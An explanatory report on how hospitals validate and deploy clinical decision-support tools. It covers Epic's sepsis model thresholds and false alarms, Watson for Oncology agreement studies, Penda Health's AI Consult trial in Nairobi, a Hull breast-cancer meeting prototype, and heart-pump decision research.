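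Epic replied that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. A spokesperson said that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients and that Epic advises them to validate its tools locally. The reply is fair on sepsis, because all three studies tested the first version. But it does not help hospitals that still use that version, as more than 100 organisations did in August 2025, by Epic's count.

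### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals can fine-tune its parameters on the records of their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed a large academic hospital that treats complicated cases. Emory in Georgia contributed six academic and community hospitals. MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. All four systems had fine-tuned the model before putting it into use. To compare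 the systems, the researchers applied the Sepsis-3 definition everywhere and found the score at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
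| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 did better than the first version in all four systems. On the same encounters, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 0.07 to 0.14. The new model also largely passed the test that the old one had failed in Michigan. When the researchers used only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often done when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the silent trial at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used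 only scores from before the first lactate test.

Version 2 did best in hospitals where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Patients there range from nearly healthy to dying, so they are easier to rank than patients in intensive care, who are all very ill. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within their own hospitals, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

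Laboratory routines also affected the results. In the first hour, version 2 gives no reliable score without a complete blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the result was available. These were 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10 percent of Emory's. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity from 60 percent to about 42 percent at Michigan and 54 percent at Emory. A hospital could make the model more useful by drawing and testing blood faster, without changing the software.

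The study may also have overstated the model's accuracy, because staff could see its alerts. A nurse or doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics. Since these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, an alert can help create the diagnosis that makes it count as correct. The overall sepsis rate did not change after the hospitals introduced version 2, which suggests that this effect was small. The silent trial also supports the results, because the model had an AUROC of 0.89 when nobody could react to its scores.

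### Why the same sensitivity produces different false alarms

The model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases in both Michigan and Oregon, but its warnings were correct twice as often in Oregon. The reason lies in the formula for PPV, where prevalence is the share of patients with sepsis:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line gives the patients whom the model flags correctly. The part in square brackets adds those whom it flags wrongly.

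Out of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60 percent of them, or about 25. With a specificity of 0.83, it also wrongly flags 17 percent of the other 959, or about 163. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 25 / (25 + 163), or 13 percent.

Out of 1,000 encounters at Oregon, 64 involve sepsis, and the model flags about 38 of them. It also wrongly flags 12 percent of the other 936, or about 112. So about 38 of the 150 flagged encounters, or 25 percent, involve sepsis. The published figure is 26 percent because the researchers used unrounded numbers.

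Oregon's PPV is higher than Michigan's because Oregon has more sepsis and higher specificity, and the two matter about equally. Changing only one at a time, Michigan's PPV would be about 18 percent with Oregon's specificity and about 19 percent with Oregon's sepsis rate. The formula also explains why MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon. Sepsis was so rare at MetroHealth that false alarms outnumbered true ones, even though only a small share of patients without sepsis triggered an alarm.

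### What happens when a hospital copies a threshold

If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than the 60 percent of sepsis cases it catches there at a threshold of 14. If sensitivity fell to 35 percent (a figure chosen only for illustration), the model would find 14 of the 41 patients with sepsis instead of 25. There would also be fewer false alarms, and staff might well conclude that the tool had improved, because they receive no alerts about the patients it misses.

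If Emory adopts Michigan's threshold of 14, the model catches more than 60 percent of sepsis cases, but it also flags every patient without sepsis who scores between 14 and 36. Staff will notice this error within days because they have to respond to the alerts.

A common starting threshold from the vendor does not solve the problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2 and left the final choice to each health system. At Michigan, this threshold would miss more than 40 percent of the cases in the study. In the other three systems, it would catch more than 60 percent but raise more false alarms than the thresholds in the table.

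A score of 60 from the model doesn't mean a 60 percent risk of sepsis. Fine-tuning gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a score of 25 may not mean the same thing at two hospitals. Even a single health system may need several thresholds. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity across all encounters, but the best threshold for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18.

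### One hospital stay, many scores

The PPVs above come from encounter-level analysis, which treats each encounter as one case and counts sepsis as detected if the model's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Prediction-level analysis evaluates each score separately, by whether sepsis follows within a fixed time.

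For example, a patient's score might stay above the threshold all Monday afternoon before he develops sepsis on Thursday. At the encounter level, this counts as one correct warning. At the prediction level with a 12-hour limit, every high score on Monday is a false alarm. If his scores are low on Thursday morning, they count as misses.

With a limit of four hours, PPV in the four health systems fell to between 2 and 4 percent, and the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. With a limit of 12 hours, staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within that limit. The encounter-level figures are a reasonable guide for a hospital where a high score puts a patient on a list that a team reviews during the stay. Where a high score instead interrupts a nurse who is expected to act at once, the prediction-level figures are closer to what the nurse experiences.

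Tuttle and colleagues found a much larger gap in a preprint on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. They argue that the usual per-patient method overstates the model's performance. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm because their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

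This criticism is sound, but 0.62 is probably too pessimistic for a hospital that has fine-tuned the model. Tufts used the version without local training. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which excludes any accuracy the model gains from the fact that sepsis mostly begins early. Dutta and colleagues, with a locally trained model, found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours.

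Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for a few hours. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert in the four health systems. This substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. At Tufts, the same pause lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suspect that early false alarms blocked later warnings for patients who were about to develop sepsis. A hospital that silences alerts should test the model with the pause switched on.

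### What local validation can establish

Besides testing the data and the scores, a silent trial shows how many alerts each threshold would produce on each ward. At Mass General Brigham, the team first matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' own data fields, then checked their computer queries and sepsis definitions against 35 patient records. A local test can also show whether the model works worse for some groups. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those due to different sepsis rates.

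The results apply only to the period of the test. Dutta and colleagues saw no drift between March and August 2024, but the alerts in early 2020 changed within weeks. A hospital needs to repeat the test when its patients, laboratory methods or software change, and to monitor the number of alerts between tests.

A silent trial does not show whether staff will act well on an alert. The validation of version 2 in four health systems does not show this either, because the researchers did not design it to measure the effect on deaths or other outcomes.

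Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's sepsis model. After a hospital introduced alerts based on the first version, the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44 percent lower. But like the Pittsburgh study, this one compared two periods, and it identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the alerts saved nobody.

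### Who should choose the threshold

An analyst can calculate how many sepsis cases each threshold detects and how many false alarms it produces, but choosing a threshold also means deciding how many unnecessary checks are worth one earlier diagnosis. At the Michigan threshold in the table, staff would check about 188 patients in every 1,000 encounters to find 25 with sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, that would be about 31 hours of work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what staff would otherwise do with the time, and on how many of the 25 they would have recognised anyway.

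No technical standard determines how high a sepsis model's positive predictive value (PPV) must be. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work that suggested 60 percent as a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV of version 2 did not exceed 50 percent at any threshold, even at scores that few patients reached. A hospital that required 60 percent could not use the model, while one with a dedicated team to check patients might accept 13 percent.

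Physicians therefore need to take part because they can judge the harm of a late diagnosis and of unnecessary antibiotics. Nurses know how many alerts they can answer on a night shift, and in Michigan their reports led the hospital to act. Managers decide whether to fund a team that checks alerts before they reach the ward. Epic's position is similar in one respect, as it told Jercich's publication that each health system must set thresholds for each type of user. Singh points out in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-funded hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

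*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older sepsis alert for emergency departments. An earlier tool had produced so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it, so the developers chose a threshold for the new one that was meant to prevent alert fatigue. Its sensitivity was 76 percent instead of the planned 80, and they openly accepted the additional missed cases in return for fewer false alarms.

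## Treatment advice and local protocols: Watson for Oncology and language-model assistants

Researchers can check a sepsis warning against what later happened to the patient. Treatment advice is harder to check because nobody sees how the patient would have done on a different treatment. Many studies have therefore compared a tool's advice with the decisions of the hospital's own doctors. This method is limited because good doctors at different hospitals can treat the same patient differently and both be right.

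### Why good hospitals treat the same patient differently

The best treatment can depend on where a patient is treated. In a large city, a surgeon treating a woman with a small tumour in one breast may remove only the tumour and send her for several weeks of radiotherapy. If the nearest radiotherapy machine is 300 kilometres away and she cannot stay there, removing the whole breast may suit her better, because she may then not need radiotherapy. Insurance coverage for a drug may also differ between countries. An operation that is the best option where surgeons do it every week can be a bad one where they do it twice a year.

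National guidelines also differ, sometimes by a lot. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, lists a study that compared a breast-cancer team's recommendations with the guidelines of two cancer organisations, the American NCCN and the European ESMO. In the more aggressive of two scenarios, the team recommended chemotherapy for 60 percent of patients. The American guideline recommended it for 97 percent of these patients and 88 percent of the others, while the European guideline recommended it for 55 percent and 22 percent. Out of 100 such patients, about 93 would get chemotherapy under the American guideline and 42 under the European one. The comparison does not show which patients would live longer.

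A hospital's local protocol settles these questions for its staff. A tool built around another hospital's protocol may recommend a drug that the pharmacy does not stock, which wastes a few minutes. It may also recommend a drug that is safe only with regular heart scans that the hospital cannot provide. The second mistake can harm the patient, even though the same advice would have been good at the other hospital.

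### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose specialists taught the system which treatments they would choose for example cases. Doctors elsewhere entered a patient's details and got back a list of treatments sorted into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended", as Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*. The product's selling point was the judgement of these specialists, who treated American patients at a rich, highly specialised hospital.

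Hospitals in several Asian countries compared the system's advice with the decisions of their own tumour boards, the meetings where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on each patient's treatment. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects some of the agreement rates. The two Thai rows come from one project with 590 cases, some past and some new.

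| | Breast | Lung | Colon | Rectal | Gastric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 92.7% | – |
| Thailand, past cases | 70% | 93% | 90% | 94% | 82% |
| Thailand, new cases | 72% | 87% | 95% | 76% | 71% |
| China | 79.0% | 96.9% | – | – | – |

Doctors in India and China agreed with the system at similar rates on lung cancer but at different rates on breast cancer. In an earlier Thai review, disagreements with the system were often due to regional guidelines, while in China they were mainly due to economic constraints. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what a hospital could offer or what its national experts advised, and a more accurate model trained on the same New York preferences would have had the same problem.

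Average agreement can also hide which patients the advice fits worst. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91 percent agreement for 250 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. Agreement was 94 percent for stage II colon cancer but only 72 percent for stage II rectal cancer.

Some of the variation is probably due to chance. In the Thai project, agreement on cervical cancer was 56 percent for past cases and 78 percent for new ones, while agreement on ovarian cancer fell from 79 to 63 percent. Many studies were small. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer at a Korean hospital. In a sample that size, an agreement rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. IBM also took part in some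 of the research. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) tested the system at a Bangkok hospital, and several members of the research team worked for IBM Watson Health.

IBM no longer offers Watson for Oncology. In 2022 it sold much of Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. Companies give up products for many reasons, so the sale is not evidence that the advice harmed anyone. But the agreement studies could not have shown that the advice was safe, no matter how many hospitals repeated them.

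### Why agreement is a poor measure of safety

The rate at which a tool agrees with a tumour board does not show whether either is right. Suppose they agree on 91 of 100 patients. The tool has changed nothing in those 91 cases, and both may be wrong if the board is behind the latest evidence. In the other nine, the board may have been right every time, or the tool may have identified nine mistakes.

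The rate also depends on what researchers count as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the board's choice appeared under either "Recommended" or "For consideration". Under this rule, a system that lists more options will match more boards' choices, even if the longer list is less useful. For another tool, a lung-cancer assistant, the systematic review reports 57 percent exact agreement with the recorded treatments and 79 percent when partial matches count. For a second version of the tool, the corresponding figures were 27 and 76 percent.

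Agreement can also rise because doctors follow the tool. A breast-cancer team agreed with a program called OncoDoc2 in 72.9 percent of cases without using it and 93.4 percent with it. This change improved care if the program's guideline was right for those patients, but if it was wrong for some of them, the team gave up better plans of its own.

Advice can follow local guidelines and still be dangerous. The Kenyan review discussed earlier, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found that the assistant's guidance on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99 percent of encounters. Those encounters must include most of the 7.8 percent in which the reviewers found actively harmful advice. For example, a reply can recommend the right antibiotic but also an unsafe dose of another drug.

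Low agreement is equally hard to interpret, as the disagreements in China over cost show. A better test would have independent experts judge the board's plan and the tool's plan without knowing which is which, and rate how much harm each mistake could do. Another would track patients' outcomes. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied how agreement on gastric cancer treatment related to prognosis at a hospital in Qingdao, China. This comparison is closer to the right question but needs careful interpretation, because patients whose treatment everyone agrees on may be easier to treat, and patients who could not afford the recommended drug may be poorer and sicker to begin with.

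### AI Consult in Nairobi

Language-model assistants make it much easier to adapt advice to local practice, because a hospital can describe its protocols in ordinary language instead of retraining a model. The largest studies of this come from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. These are primary-care clinics, not hospitals, and most patients have infections or other common complaints. Patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, then do a supervised internship, and often work without a senior doctor to consult.

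Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks a clinical officer's notes while the patient is still there. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed it. From 2019, the clinics used decision trees for common conditions. Together with other improvements, the trees raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent, but they covered only a narrow range of conditions. In 2024 Penda added a language model that staff could consult by clicking a button. Staff used it in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

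The next version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinical officer finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green mark means no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but may then leave the plan unchanged.

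Penda supplied its local knowledge in the prompt, the written instructions that go to the model along with the notes. The prompt described the diseases common in Kenya and the clinics' resources and care protocols, summarized local guidelines, and gave examples of what should get a red, yellow or green response. Here too, Penda had to balance missed problems against false alarms, but it adjusted the balance by rewording examples rather than changing a numerical threshold. Missing vital signs triggered a red warning. An incomplete medical history did too at first, but Penda relaxed that rule after finding that clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too much to satisfy it.

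The timing of warnings mattered as much as their wording. In early tests, the software checked the notes only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the visit, so a patient could have the drugs before the warning appeared. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

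Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The study compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

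| Type of error | Without the tool, from March | With the tool, from March | Relative reduction, from March | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The tool reduced all four types of error, but raters still judged that half of the treatment plans contained a meaningful error. Their agreement on what counted as an error was only fair by the usual statistical measure.

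### What changed with training and support

During the first month, clinicians had some initial training but no continuing support, and they left a red warning unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits. Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians without access to it. Their plans would have stayed red at about the same rate, which means the warnings had barely changed what clinicians did.

From March, Penda appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach their colleagues, discussed real cases at training sessions, and told each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with others. The share of warnings left unresolved fell to 20 percent in the group with access and stayed at 40 percent in the other. Treatment errors had fallen by a statistically uncertain 4 percent in the first month and were now 13 percent lower.

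Support is a plausible explanation, but Penda had also changed the tool. Its staff watched clinicians at work and found that answers arrived too slowly to be useful, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Red warnings also did not always appear on the screen at first. The improvement after February reflects both these repairs and the coaching, and the study cannot separate their effects. The reduction in errors with tests was slightly larger in the first month than in the later period with support.

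Two deaths illustrate why it matters whether staff see a warning. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the recommendation. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had raised several red warnings that nobody could see. A silent trial protects patients from untested advice but also withholds advice that might have helped.

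Summarising Kenyan guidelines in the prompt brought the tool's advice closer to local practice, but clinicians still asked for more adaptation to local conditions. They said the advice did not match Kenyan guidelines for meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies, and they wanted it to reflect which drugs were available. One clinician complained of red warnings for prescribing an injection, even after documenting that the patient vomited everything.

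OpenAI's involvement is another reason for caution. It funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. These physicians also judged the visits from written records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Fuller notes can make the same care look better, which may explain some of the reduction in errors.

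### The randomised trial

A randomised trial of almost the same tool, with patient outcomes, began in 16 Penda clinics four days after the first study ended. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) announced the result on 26 June. The headline is accurate, but it does not mention the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

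Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction of the effect changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The adjustment is reasonable, but the evidence of benefit is weak because the benefit appears only after adjustment and is still not statistically significant.

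The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Its results can rule out a large benefit but not a small one. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician writes, so even a useful tool can prevent few failures.

Clinicians with the tool again produced better records. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But when the trial examined several common conditions separately, it found no improvement in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescribing, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. This supports the suspicion that part of the earlier gain reflected better notes rather than better care, but does not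 prove it, because some of these comparisons involved few patients.

The physicians also examined 1,000 red warnings. They judged 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, 4 percent neutral, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in 57 percent. In 72 percent of cases, the physicians thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so clinicians may have had less encouragement than in March. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from earlier versions of the tool.

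Stories of individual patients suggest that the tool can help. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her recognise signs of a heart defect in an infant, which she says she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such a case is compatible with the trial's finding of no clear benefit, because serious conditions of this kind are too rare to show up among 9,691 patients. Rare harms could go undetected for the same reason. The trial found no serious event that the tool had caused, but Agweyu and colleagues stress that it was too small to establish equal safety.

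### A system for breast-cancer meetings in Hull

*Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (Dhiman, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for breast-cancer team meetings in Hull, England. It records and transcribes the discussion, extracts a description of each case, and searches 177 pages of national guidelines for the five most relevant passages. The language model MedGemma then uses these to suggest treatments. Everything runs on one small computer, so patient data need not leave the hospital.

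The team consulted two meeting coordinators and 12 clinicians. The coordinators said they spent days collecting information from systems that do not exchange data and copying it into a cancer register. They thought automatic transcripts, summaries and records of decisions would be most useful. The clinicians also wanted case summaries, along with estimates of prognosis, treatment suggestions based on guidelines, and help finding clinical trials. They worried about whether the system could handle cases where a patient has several acceptable treatments. Both groups raised the difficulty of connecting the system to existing software, and the coordinators asked how recording the meetings would affect governance.

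The clinicians gave their answers, which are useful, after a demonstration of the system, so they could comment on its design more easily than on whether to build something else. The consultation included no specialist nurses, although they belong to the team and had roles in the recorded discussions.

The test involved no patients. The hospital's team acted out discussions of cases it had seen before, which produced two recordings and six usable cases. For each case, two cancer experts marked which of 66 possible interventions the team had chosen. MedGemma answered "yes", "no" or "not enough information" for every intervention. If "not enough information" counts as "no", its answers were correct 83.6 percent of the time. But the team had chosen only about one intervention in nine, so a system that always answered "no" would have been correct almost 90 percent of the time.

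MedGemma found 14 of the 44 interventions the team had chosen (32 percent), while ChatGPT-5.2, which ran on outside servers, found six. If "not enough information" counts as "yes", ChatGPT-5.2 ranks higher, with 91 percent to MedGemma's 83 percent. Neither ranking is reliable because there were only six cases.

When the models wrote freely instead of working through the list, more than half of their suggestions were not in the team's plan. Experts judged between 47 and 78 percent of these extra suggestions clinically appropriate, so in some tests most of the disagreement was not error. When Dhiman and colleagues asked MedGemma to reconstruct the team's reasoning before recommending anything, its suggestions matched the plan more often than with a simpler prompt. But the share of extra suggestions judged appropriate fell from 78 to 53 percent, and the model invented some interventions, which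 it had not done with the simpler prompt.

### Why open-ended use is harder to assure

A sepsis score gives one number for one condition, so a hospital can define a false alarm and a missed case, count both, and choose a threshold. An assistant that comments on any patient can make mistakes that nobody listed beforehand, and some are more serious than others. The 66-item list in Hull treated every intervention alike, as Dhiman and colleagues admit, although omitting chemotherapy has different consequences from omitting a biopsy.

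Agweyu and colleagues also call it an open question which main outcome suits a general-purpose tool across all of primary care. Treatment failure within 14 days is a fair measure for a chest infection but a poor one for high blood pressure, where a mistake may cause harm years later. Simulations for their trial suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

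Reviewing samples of the answers is more practical, but it takes a lot of work. If reviewers find no harmful answer among 300, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, but only for the kind of question they sampled. A hospital that uses an assistant for 20 different tasks would have to review 6,000 answers to be as confident about each. AI Consult produced more than 8,000 responses a day during the study, so even a 1 percent rate would mean more than 80 harmful responses a day, though staff would ignore many of them.

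The result of a safety review also depends on who does it. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team checked 100 cases from an early version in 2024 and found no harmful advice. The physicians who reviewed encounters from July to September that year found it in 7.8 percent. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 100 cases would contain no harmful advice. Either the tool had changed, or the two groups defined harm differently. A safety case that relies on such a review should state what the reviewers counted as harmful and who employed them.

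The model behind the tool also changes over time. The trial enrolled patients until July 2025 with GPT-4o and reported in June 2026. Korom and colleagues note that more capable models appeared after their own study began, and Penda designed the tool so that the model could be replaced. A new model may well be better on average, but the prompt's examples were tuned to the old one, and the new one may give red warnings in different cases. The hospital would need to run the same local test cases after every change of model or prompt, and to track how often each colour appears.

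Regulators do not always share this work. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In Britain, software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device, and the title of the Hull paper classes the system as one.

Limiting what an assistant can do makes it easier to test. AI Consult is narrower than a chat window because the software determines when the model runs and what form the answer takes. The Mayo Clinic physicians who tried a general-purpose assistant gradually moved from clinical questions to documentation and research, so a test of the first month's uses would have missed much of what they later used it for. A fixed list like the one in Hull lets evaluators count errors, but it also prevents the model from suggesting anything that is not on the list.

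Documentation has its own hazards, though hospitals may be drawn to start there because it seems harmless, and staff in Hull saw it as the most credible early use. The version of the speech software that performed best overall recognised only 28 percent of the selected clinical terms on one recording and 58 percent on the other. If a summary names the wrong breast or tumour type, the next doctor may choose the wrong treatment even if the assistant recommended nothing.

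## Heart-pump decisions and feeding-tube checks: asking staff before building

The clinicians in Hull commented on a system that its developers had already built. Two other research teams went into hospitals before anyone had settled what the software would do or who would use it, and both found that the obvious place to put it was wrong. One team wanted to help doctors decide which patients should get a mechanical heart pump. The other wanted to help staff check whether a feeding tube had reached the stomach.

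### How doctors decide on a heart pump

A ventricular assist device is a pump that surgeons implant to take over part of the heart's work. For many people with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, it is the only chance of a longer life, but many die soon after the operation. Predicting how each patient would do might help doctors choose those who would benefit.

Yang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Heart Pump Implant Decision Process*, studied how clinicians at three hospitals decided whether to implant a heart pump. They decided during ward rounds, in hallway conversations and in team meetings, and hardly ever at a computer. Senior cardiologists and surgeons made the decisions, while nurse practitioners, coordinators and social workers used the computers. The doctors saw most patients as textbook cases and felt no need for software. When they wanted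 a second opinion, they trusted a colleague far more than a program.

Most decision-support tools depend on a doctor noticing that she needs help and then opening the program, which would rarely have happened at these hospitals.

Three of the same researchers then designed a tool to fit these habits and took it to three hospitals, two of them from the first study. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) also report in *Unremarkable AI* what had happened to earlier prediction tools at one of these hospitals, Hospital C. Its cardiologists had chosen a model supported by five randomised trials. A nurse practitioner typed in the data for every patient, and the team looked at the prediction in its meeting. They stopped after a year because two journal articles had reported that the models were "horribly mis-calibrated", meaning that the predicted risks did not match what happened to patients. The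 hospital's record system also contained four other models, but nobody used them because staff had to enter all the data by hand. Automatic data entry might have led staff to use those four, but it would not have corrected the first model's predictions.

### A forecast in the corner of a slide

The researchers chose to present their forecast at the weekly team meeting. Nearly everyone involved in the decision attends, and a computer is already running. Other hospitals hold similar meetings because American heart-pump programmes must involve several professions in patients' care. The proposed software would take a patient's data from the electronic record and produce the slide for the discussion. Most of the slide shows the patient's history and test results. A small chart in the top right corner shows the predicted chance of survival after an implant and the most likely causes of death.

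The team put the chart in the corner so that doctors could ignore it when its forecast matched their own judgment, which the team expected would usually be the case. When the two differed, everyone in the room would see it, and the senior doctor might feel obliged to explain the decision. A nurse could point to the chart instead of claiming to know better than a surgeon. The slide would also save staff preparation time, giving them a reason to use the software even if they had no interest in forecasts.

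The meeting mattered more at some hospitals than at others, which is a weakness of this approach. If the senior doctors have already decided in the hallway, the chart comes too late to affect the decision.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Staff sat by rank, and only those near the head of the table spoke | Cardiologists and surgeons led, without a vote | Many people spoke, and everyone voted |
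| What staff could see | A projection too small for most to read, and thick printouts | Not observed | A large projection and printouts |
| Experience with models | None reported; had recently moved from paper records | Own statisticians and research on pump risks, but little use in decisions | Had tried one model for a year |
| Test of the slide | Shown in a meeting, with fewer interviews | Interviews only | Shown in a meeting, with interviews |

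In Hospital A, a small chart on the screen would have been useless to most people in the room, so the forecast would have to be on the printout. Hospital B had the most expertise in modelling, yet its doctors called themselves "very minimalist" about using models for their own patients, so technical skill was a poor predictor of whether a hospital would use the tool.

### What the mock-up revealed

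The researchers wanted to show the slide during decisions about real patients, but no hospital allowed it because the slide might have influenced a life-and-death choice. Instead, they used a mock-up without a working model and two invented cases that clinicians had assembled from former patients' data. They interviewed nine senior cardiologists and surgeons and eight other clinicians, such as nurse practitioners. Six doctors from other specialties said they held similar meetings about difficult operations.

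None of the heart-pump clinicians objected to having a forecast in the meeting. One senior doctor explained that a model draws on thousands of cases, whereas "I'm looking at 100 and overweighting the last three I saw". The nurses and coordinators were the most enthusiastic about the slide, because they often doubted that doctors listened to them. They said that cardiologists had incentives to implant more pumps, and in sicker patients, while nurses and coordinators cared for the people who did badly afterwards. They therefore gave more weight to quality of life, but the chart predicted survival. Developers can easily change what a model should predict while the chart is only a drawing, but once they have trained and validated the model on survival data, they would have to collect new data and start again.

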